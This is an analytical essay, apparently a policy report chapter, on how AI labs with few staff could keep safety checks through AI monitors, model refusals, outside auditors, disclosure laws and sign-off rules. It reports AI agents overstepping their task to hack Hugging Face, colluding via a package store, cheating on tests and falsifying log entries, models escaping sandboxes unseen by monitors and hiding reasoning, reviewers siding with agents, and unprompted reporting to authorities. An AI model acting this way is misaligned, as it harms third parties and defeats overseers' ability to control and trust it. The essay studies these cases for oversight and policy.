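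All three dismissed employees had worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluation group that OpenAI had asked to examine the hack independently. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a four-page letter that the three published on 8 October. They denied leaking to The Information concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to restrict METR's access, and wrote that current staff had become afraid to speak.

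Each reported being given a different reason. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it had not done so.

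OpenAI denied that the dismissals were retaliation. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and the violations went beyond their work with the outside evaluators. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI also said it remained committed to outside evaluation.

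Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not published the details of any violation, perhaps to protect confidential information, and the three have an interest in defending their conduct. Both sides could be partly right if the three broke a rule that managers enforce more strictly against critics. But when a company doesn't explain what its staff did wrong, the people who remain may avoid even permitted conversations with outside investigators.

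Tighter security could have prevented part of this dispute. RAND's SL3 includes access permissions that expire unless renewed. With such a system, Wang would have lost access to the inbox automatically. A written list of what Korbak could tell METR would also make it easier to judge whether he said too much, but neither side has published one. These precautions would matter more at a lab of 50, where three dismissals could remove everyone who deals with outside investigators.

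## AI systems as monitors and refusers in place of people

A lab that has lost most of its staff could in principle have its AI agents do what those people did. One model could read another's work and flag what looks wrong, and an agent could refuse a dangerous order or report it. Labs already rely on models to check other models, and some developers now train their models to refuse certain orders even from the company.

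### Models that watch other models

An AI monitor is a model that reviews an agent's actions and often the agent's written reasoning. The monitor can block a step or alert a person. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes these monitors, which developers often build from their own models, as the main oversight of agents inside AI companies. OpenAI also runs fixed tests, monitors models during training and uses auditing agents to search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

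These monitors protect a lab only where it uses them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran without the company's automatic review system, because OpenAI had turned off safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. OpenAI concludes in its *Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. The company says it has since "expanded the coverage of our monitoring systems", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes continuous monitoring of OpenAI's research models. Wider coverage is an improvement, but outsiders would also need to know what share of agents still runs unmonitored and how much the monitors miss.

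### The UK tests of December 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before their release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI warned in May that monitorability could decline. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

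凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Reading an agent's written reasoning reveals less when the agent can do more without writing anything down. Recent models were also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often this happens in ordinary use.

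In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for a newer model that AISI calls DERWENT, whose developer it has not named.

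The 45% leaves out the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64% of the total. Across all runs, about 16% ended in an escape that the monitor missed. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, so the result doesn't mean that monitors have stopped working. But a lab with 1,000 staff has people who might notice what a monitor misses, and the example lab has given up most of those people.

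Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) also concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Their paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how different stages of training affect what that reasoning reveals.

### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit particular software flaws. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents discovered they could leave one another notes in a shared store of software packages.

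Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but gave them free use of its models. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, most of them about ways to cheat on the test. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the scoring worked.

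Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One agent's justification for carrying on was "task impossible, peers doing it".

A few agents held back. One judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, a second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first dropped it. More agents may have objected, because some of the investigators' searches covered only 10 to 30 transcripts.

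No agent tried to alert a person, although a search of all the roughly 1,300 transcripts found between three and six that had considered it. Some treated it as outside their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead, treating it as the proper authority.

If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance of none doing so would have been about one in 170,000. Either each agent's chance was far below 1% or the agents were not independent, and both are likely. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

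The case is limited as evidence because OpenAI never intended to release this model and nobody had given the agents a way to report problems. A model trained to object, and given a clear person to report to, might have behaved quite differently. But the case does undermine the hope that some agent will speak up simply because there are many of them.

### Who noticed

OpenAI's staff and security tools picked up several signs before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which investigators traced to agents using the package store to communicate. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They closed that route, and the tests resumed three days later.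 The leaders in charge of incident response still had not realized that the agents were coordinating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company both missed warnings and failed to act on them.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, when a language model sorting its security data flagged the break-in, according to SecurityBrief UK. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 entries. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July, this time about its own infrastructure, and linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face the next day, nine days after the attack had begun in earnest.

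This is good evidence that AI can help a small team notice an attack. But a large staff does not guarantee that an attack will be prevented. OpenAI had thousands of employees, and its people had seen enough to be worried, but the information never reached the right leaders in a form they understood. A staff of 50 might have passed it on faster, but might also have had nobody free to look into the alert of 27 June.

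### AI reviewers that took the agents' side

Wijk and colleagues had to use AI for their own investigation because most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if each were only two million tokens, a person reading at the speed used earlier for Anthropic's agents would need about 130,000 hours to read 1,300 transcripts. That would take the example lab's 50 people 65 weeks of full-time reading.

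They therefore gave most of the reading to copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. These analysis agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and produced more than a thousand pages of reports that often failed to highlight the main findings. Wijk and colleagues thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

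The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had given it a harmless-sounding description. The first reviewer's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer thought the first might have made the incident sound too serious, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

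About 5% of the attacking agents were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the AI reviewers had lied, but were not confident they would have detected lying. They could not have done the investigation in the time they had without these reviewers. A lab with few people would probably face the same choice between an unreliable review of nearly everything and a careful human review of very little.

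### Telling models to refuse

Monitoring would not stop a leader who controlled the monitors. To stop such a leader, the AI agents doing the work would have to refuse to cooperate, as civil servants and strikers did in Berlin in 1920.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its models, and the company uses the document in training. Like Forethought, they worry that AI could replace the people, or "many hands", whose cooperation a power grab has always needed, so they ask Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of those hands. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power is subject to real checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

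*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters and an employee who won't break antitrust law. The passage adds, "This is true even if the request comes from Anthropic itself."

In the late-2025 version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI promised not to let people use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life, and told the models to obey applicable laws. These are mostly promises about how OpenAI will run its models, whereas Anthropic explicitly tells its model to refuse Anthropic itself.

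In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed a different standard, under which developers would design agents to refuse to break the law, above all criminal and constitutional law, whoever gives the order. They call an agent that serves its user without regard to the law an "AI henchman". Under their proposal, agents would have legal duties but not legal rights, and governments in particular should use only agents that follow the law.

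The advantage of this standard is that legislatures and courts decide what the law is, so neither the AI company nor the model has to decide what counts as legitimate. It also matches the rule for soldiers, who must disobey plainly unlawful orders. But an elected leader can dismantle checks on their power through a series of lawful steps. The early stages of a power grab inside a lab, such as restricting a new model to three executives, may also be legal. Anthropic's broader test covers such cases, but it depends much more on the model's judgment.

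### Do models refuse?

The evidence on whether AI models would refuse harmful orders as people might is thin and mixed. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people and AI models to report die rolls on someone else's behalf, and told some of them to cheat as much as possible for money. Fewer than half of the people did so, while the models usually complied. Explicitly banning cheating in the instructions reduced the models' cheating. Those models are now old, and lying about a die roll is very different from helping with a coup. In AISI's sandbox test, Mythos 5.2 refused 64% of the time when ordered to break out of a test environment, but that order also differs from one to help someone seize power.

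Even a high refusal rate may offer little protection, because a leader can ask again. One report from 100 employees may be enough to expose a crime, whereas one copy of a model that agrees to help may be enough to carry it out. If each copy independently refuses an order 99% of the time, a leader who gives the order to 500 copies has about a 99% chance that at least one obeys. At a refusal rate of 64%, ten copies give about the same chance. A leader who needs human help runs out of people to ask, and each person asked can warn the others.

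An AI agent's refusals are a much stronger safeguard when the agent can also report them. If every refusal of a very serious order alerted a person whom the leader could not dismiss, a model that refused 99% of the time would give the leader only a 1% chance of succeeding before anyone knew.

### Should an AI report wrongdoing?

In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4 had sometimes acted against users engaged in serious wrongdoing during tests. Researchers had given the model access to email, evidence of the wrongdoing, and instructions to act boldly. In some runs it locked the user out of computer systems, or emailed journalists and law enforcement. In one, it wrote to American regulators about a drug company's faked trial data. Many people online were appalled that a product might inform on its customers. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that this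 did not happen in normal use and required unusually free access to tools and unusual instructions.

A later Anthropic study tested 14 models from several developers in scenarios built from 111 short instructions covering many behaviours, such as deception and flattery. In scenarios set inside invented organisations, some models reported plainly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets, as wrongdoing.

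False alarms are the strongest argument against letting models contact the authorities. Suppose the example lab's agents complete 100,000 pieces of work a month, five of which involve real wrongdoing. If the agents recognise 90% of these and wrongly report 0.1% of the rest, they will send about 100 false reports and four or five true ones each month. No police force would want to receive so many false reports from every company that uses AI. An agent also sees only the files it is working with, and someone could plant false evidence to get a rival investigated.

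The argument for letting AI agents report misconduct is that they may soon be the only witnesses apart from the people responsible. If only five people know about a test result and all five want to hide it, the agents that ran the test are the only others who could reveal it, and they have no salary, shares or visa to lose.

Anthropic and OpenAI have so far both decided against having their models report misconduct to outsiders on their own initiative. Askell and colleagues accept that an AI could in principle be right to report severe misconduct this way after trying everything else. But they ask Claude to rule out unauthorised reporting for now, because they think its judgment is not yet good enough and society is not ready. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example.

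That seems right for emails to the police, but it doesn't rule out reports that a company has authorised. At two hours each, a hundred false reports a month would take 200 hours, about one person's full-time work. Even a lab of 50 could spare one person. Deciding who should receive the reports is harder, because at a small lab the recipient may be involved in the conduct being reported.

### How many checks are 10,000 copies?

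Ten thousand copies of a model have the same training, so they share many flaws. The worst case is a common-cause failure, in which every copy overlooks the same fault or accepts the same bad argument, so that all 10,000 provide only one check. The July attack suggests that copies are not quite identical, since one agent refused while hundreds joined in.

Statisticians have a formula for a similar problem in surveys, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. If n answers have an average correlation of r with one another, they carry about as much information as

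n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent answers. Applied to copies of a model, it gives these figures:

| Correlation between copies | 50 copies are worth | 10,000 copies are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 34 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nobody has published the right value of r for monitoring or refusal, and the formula is only a rough guide to either. But it shows that additional copies add little if they are even slightly correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, going from 50 copies to 10,000 adds less than two independent checks. Human colleagues can be correlated too, for example when they all trust the same faulty dashboard, but they at least have different backgrounds and training.

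Using a monitor from another developer should help, though perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

### Who can take the refusal away?

A chief executive can order a new version of a model but can't easily change the consciences of 1,000 employees. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues found that a small amount of further training, costing less than 20 cents, removed many of the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A lab with full control of its own model could do at least as much.

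Labs already keep model versions with fewer safeguards for legitimate reasons, because researchers need them to measure what a model can do and to study attacks. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual cybersecurity filters, which they called crucial to their work. It also gave them a "rail-free" version for some of the analysis. Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

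Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to resist retraining, since that would prevent people from correcting its faults. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to stop helping if it has strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders are engaged in extreme misconduct, but not to deceive them, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. This precaution is sensible while nobody can be sure of a model's values, but it also means that a leader who controls the training can replace a model that refuses with one that obeys.

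Several critics have made a version of this point. Lawfare objects that a real constitution limits a ruler's power, which Anthropic's does not set out to do. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* regards it as a tool for shaping a model, with no binding force on the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, argues that it is much too early to make the document hard to amend, because it is a second draft at best and people will find mistakes in it. He is probably right, but a model's refusal is a weak check on the company if the company can remove it by amending the document.

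Automation therefore changes who could object to an improper plan. A leader might need 100 people to carry one out at a fully staffed lab, but only the three who can alter the model's training at an automated one. If each has a 90% chance of going along, as in the earlier example of a plot, there is a 73% chance that all three will. Model refusals protect much better against customers, junior staff, and thieves who can't retrain the model than against the people who run the lab.

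### What models do better than staff

A lab can test a model's refusals before relying on them. If it gives the model 3,000 improper orders and the model obeys none, the model's true rate of obeying such orders is probably below 0.1%. No employer could test its staff like that, and people are poor judges of their own courage, as shown by the students who wrongly expected that they would report an unethical study.

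A model used as a monitor or refuser has to behave the same way outside tests as it does in them. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often detect when it is testing them. In one of AISI's tests for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behavior in such a test may show only how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

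A lab can also keep a complete record of a model's work, a level of monitoring that no employee would accept. In July, though, about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained entries that agents had falsified. These were small experiments and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out subtler falsifications. A lab that relies on its logs needs to keep them where its agents can't change them.

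Finally, a model has no career to lose, and a leader can't wear it down by ignoring it for months. But switching off a monitor is easier than dismissing a person and causes less trouble afterwards. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October published a letter within about a week. A switched-off monitor can't do that, so somebody else at the lab has to notice that it's gone.

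## Outside auditors, disclosure and minimum staffing rules

People outside a lab can also notice that a monitor has gone missing, if they have access. Outside auditing is one of four main proposals for replacing the checks that staff provide. The table compares the proposals with the five things staff do for safety: noticing, understanding, refusing, reporting, and making it hard for a leader to act alone.

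| Proposal | What it could restore | Who has adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors | Noticing and understanding, and reporting if they may publish | Anthropic most fully, with trials at OpenAI, Google and Meta |
| Duties to disclose | Reporting | California and the EU, and New York from January 2027 |
| Minimum staff or human sign-off | Refusing, and all five if the people are skilled and informed | No frontier lab is under such a law |
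| Access to the best models for several institutions | Noticing, and making it hard for a leader to act alone | Several labs, mostly by choice |

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included interviews with about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff saw staffing data, employee surveys and test results for unreleased models. Anthropic also showed them figures on each stage of training and forecasts for a future model. METR was not paid, but it got free use of Anthropic's models.

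Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

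If the estimate is right, people now have about half as long to find a problem in one model before it helps build the next one.

METR also compared what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described a large speed-up from AI that had not reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

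The public wording wasn't false, but only someone who had read both versions could see what it left out. Employees might also have seen the difference, but METR was free to publish it.

In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had wrongly counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one. METR also judged the report's evidence too weak to show that the risk from automated research was very low, but accepted that conclusion because of other evidence.

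### Two and a half auditors and 3,500 employees

Anthropic had more than 3,500 employees in October, or about 1,400 for each full-time METR researcher. Over eleven weeks, METR worked roughly 1,100 hours and Anthropic's staff worked about 1.5 million.

At the example lab, a team of that size would have to make up for the 950 people who left. If each of those 950 people had a one-in-1,000 chance of noticing a particular fault, there was a 61% chance that at least one would notice it. Two and a half auditors would each need about a 32% chance of noticing the fault to do as well.

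Auditors might manage that on a question they set out to answer. METR knew what to ask about the speed of research and could spend eleven weeks on it. But Andres Freund discovered the XZ backdoor after noticing a half-second delay in a system nobody had asked him to examine, and auditors would have little chance of coming across something like that.

Auditors' interviews work at least as well in a small lab as in a large one. Suppose a tenth of the staff know about a hidden problem. Interviewing 15 randomly chosen people would have about an 80% chance of reaching at least one of them at a lab of 1,000, and about an 85% chance at a lab of 50. At the smaller lab, auditors could even interview everyone. But those who know must also be willing to talk, and talking is riskier in a small group.

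Auditors also have some independence that employees lack, since they don't work for the chief executive and shouldn't own shares in the lab. But this independence has limits. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions.

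### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered.

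Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason, particularly for people who worry that AI is already moving too fast. But the redactions leave readers unable to check the central estimate, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to verify.

Midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. This is arguably worse than a redaction, because METR never learned the answer either.

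Outside reports on AI companies can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions that the report noted. But that trial was about the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies, and METR's later questions came closer to trade secrets.

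In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest publishing a redacted audit report and giving the full version to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. The regulator's copy matters most at a small lab, where the board and executives may be under suspicion themselves. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

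### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outsiders rigorously checking a company's safety and security claims and practices, with deep and secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
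| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Training logs, computing records, past decisions and staff in several departments | Negligence, selective reporting, and practice that differs from policy |
| AAL-3 | Years | Every model, process and decision, with continuous monitoring | Subtler errors and some deliberate deception |
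| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, through several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Active attempts to deceive the auditors |

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become feasible in 2027 if large investments began soon.

METR's work at Anthropic matches AAL-2 in its length, its interviews and much of its data. But METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, which even an AAL-1 audit would normally include, and it lost the check on computing power. An AAL-2 audit would also confirm that the model being tested is the one the company uses, which would matter a great deal if a lab's leader kept a different version for private use.

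The audits available today, at AAL-1 and AAL-2, can find honest mistakes but are unlikely to find fraud. This is a serious limitation for a lab with only 50 people, because fraud there needs few accomplices.

### Employee-like access

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

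The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) describes the terms between Anthropic and METR. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

These terms are better than the old ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic block it entirely, although Anthropic made no redactions. But the design of a model is a broad category, so the new terms could still leave much evidence hidden.

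Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for an authority that can demand records and punish the bank, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

Other companies have made looser promises. Those that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI has separately promised to admit embedded auditors. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents and found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified the fixes. In October, OpenAI dismissed its technical contact for METR, which shows how much an outside investigation can depend on one employee.

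Brundage and colleagues recommend several protections for auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job at a company they had audited. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to companies paying for their own audits.

### What companies disclose about themselves

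Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. Its August report revealed that staff had left a fault in this system uncorrected for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026.

Anthropic had more than a thousand employees for much of that time, so the case shows that even a large staff can miss faults. It is less useful as evidence that disclosure helps find them, since Anthropic published the report four months after the filters had started working. But without the report, outsiders might never have learned of the fault, or of an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 and has no plans to sell.

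Anthropic also says it will let outside evaluators monitor its published measurements of its own AI research. Until they do, readers have to trust the company's figures.

### Laws on models that never leave the lab

Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that made it, often before any public release. In April 2025 the evaluation group Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an early and detailed report on how to govern internal deployment. The report warned that outside researchers would know least about the systems companies used only internally, and examined how existing rules might cover them.

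Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, analysed the laws and bills that followed.

| Law | Duties for internal use | Deadline for incident reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A confidential summary of risk assessments every quarter | 15 days | No register of the companies it covers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, and registration every two years | 72 hours | Covers only models with some connection to New York |
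| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Risk assessment throughout a model's life | Depends on the incident | Detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |

Both state laws require a report within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. They also require the largest developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a lab could run thousands of agents on its own research and argue that it was still experimenting.

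A more basic weakness of the quarterly reports is that companies send summaries instead of the underlying evidence, and nobody independently verifies them. The two versions of Anthropic's risk report show how much a careful summary can leave out. Quarterly reporting also becomes less useful as research speeds up, because at twice the old pace a quarter contains six months' worth of progress.

Incident reporting also depends on staff. A lab can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, however short the deadline, so reporting laws are most useful at labs that still have people or reliable software monitoring their agents.

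Independent audits would address the lack of verification. California's legislators took up a bill on such audits in 2026, but draft federal bills would override state AI laws, so state audit rules might not last. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an older federal proposal that senators introduced in September 2025, would let officials request a company's code, training data and model weights. But its ban on deploying a model without complying would not apply to a model used only inside the company, because the bill defines deployment as release outside the company.

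The European Union may soon test whether its law applies to what AI labs do internally. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models and fine their developers. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers think a research exemption protects such testing. Kwon and Casper read the scientific research exemption narrowly and argue that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify.

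### Minimum staffing and human sign-off

None of these laws requires a lab to employ a minimum number of people. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers may need to decide whether to require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research, but they don't propose a number or a wording. Forethought comes closer to a rule by recommending that separate human teams control different stages of development.

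The simplest staffing rule would require a frontier developer to employ a minimum number of technical staff, such as 500. The example lab could comply by hiring 450 people to label data and giving them no access to important information. The rule would also shut out a new company that had always had 50 people, even if it was well run.

A legislator could instead tie the number of people to the amount of AI work. If the rule required one qualified reviewer for every 400 agent hours a week, the example lab would need 95 reviewers for its 38,000 agent hours, almost twice its current staff. The lab would have to hire people or run fewer agents. But it could also move its agents to chips that worked twice as fast, which would halve the hours and the number of reviewers required without reducing the work.

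A sign-off rule would be easier for a small lab to follow. It might read:

> No training run above 10^26 operations may begin until three named employees, none of whom reports to another, have reviewed the plan and confirmed in writing that they understand and accept its risks.

This would give three people a formal right to refuse, and a leader would have to explain the plan to them. Many US proposals already use a threshold of 10^26 operations, but a lab might avoid it by splitting a large run into smaller ones. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can keep adjusting a model already in use, so there may be no clear moment to demand a signature.

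People can also sign a plan they don't understand. If each of the three signers has a 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw in the plan, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. If they know so little that each has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one will spot it falls to 6%. The paperwork looks the same in both cases, and a chief executive who wanted quick approval would have good reason to appoint signers who know little.

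Comprehension audits, in which independent experts question people about their own work, could expose signers who don't understand what they approve. An auditor could also mix flawed plans in with the real ones. If the signers approved most of the flawed plans, their signatures would no longer count. The law would need to protect anyone who refused to sign, and could require the lab to report each refusal to a regulator so that a leader couldn't quietly replace the signer.

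The same test could replace a fixed headcount. American nuclear regulators now let some applicants propose their own crew size but require them to justify it. A lab could also propose a staff of 50 if it showed outside auditors that those 50 could find planted faults, explain their critical systems and handle several emergencies at once. This approach seems better than any number a legislator could choose today, but it would need a regulator with enough expertise to tell a hard test from an easy one.

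### Sharing access to the best models

If several institutions had access to a lab's most capable model, rather than only the lab's executives, they could check the lab. With that model, a government institute or university could look for hidden loyalties in the lab's other systems, test the lab's claims, and see how capable its AI had become.

Some outside auditing already happens. METR says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and that these companies have given it access to models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release. A lab could still give outsiders a weaker version of its model, or withdraw their access just when it had something to hide.

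Sharing also gives attackers more targets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used a large amount of credit. In May they probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards. A stolen key to an unreleased model that was good at hacking could have done far more damage.

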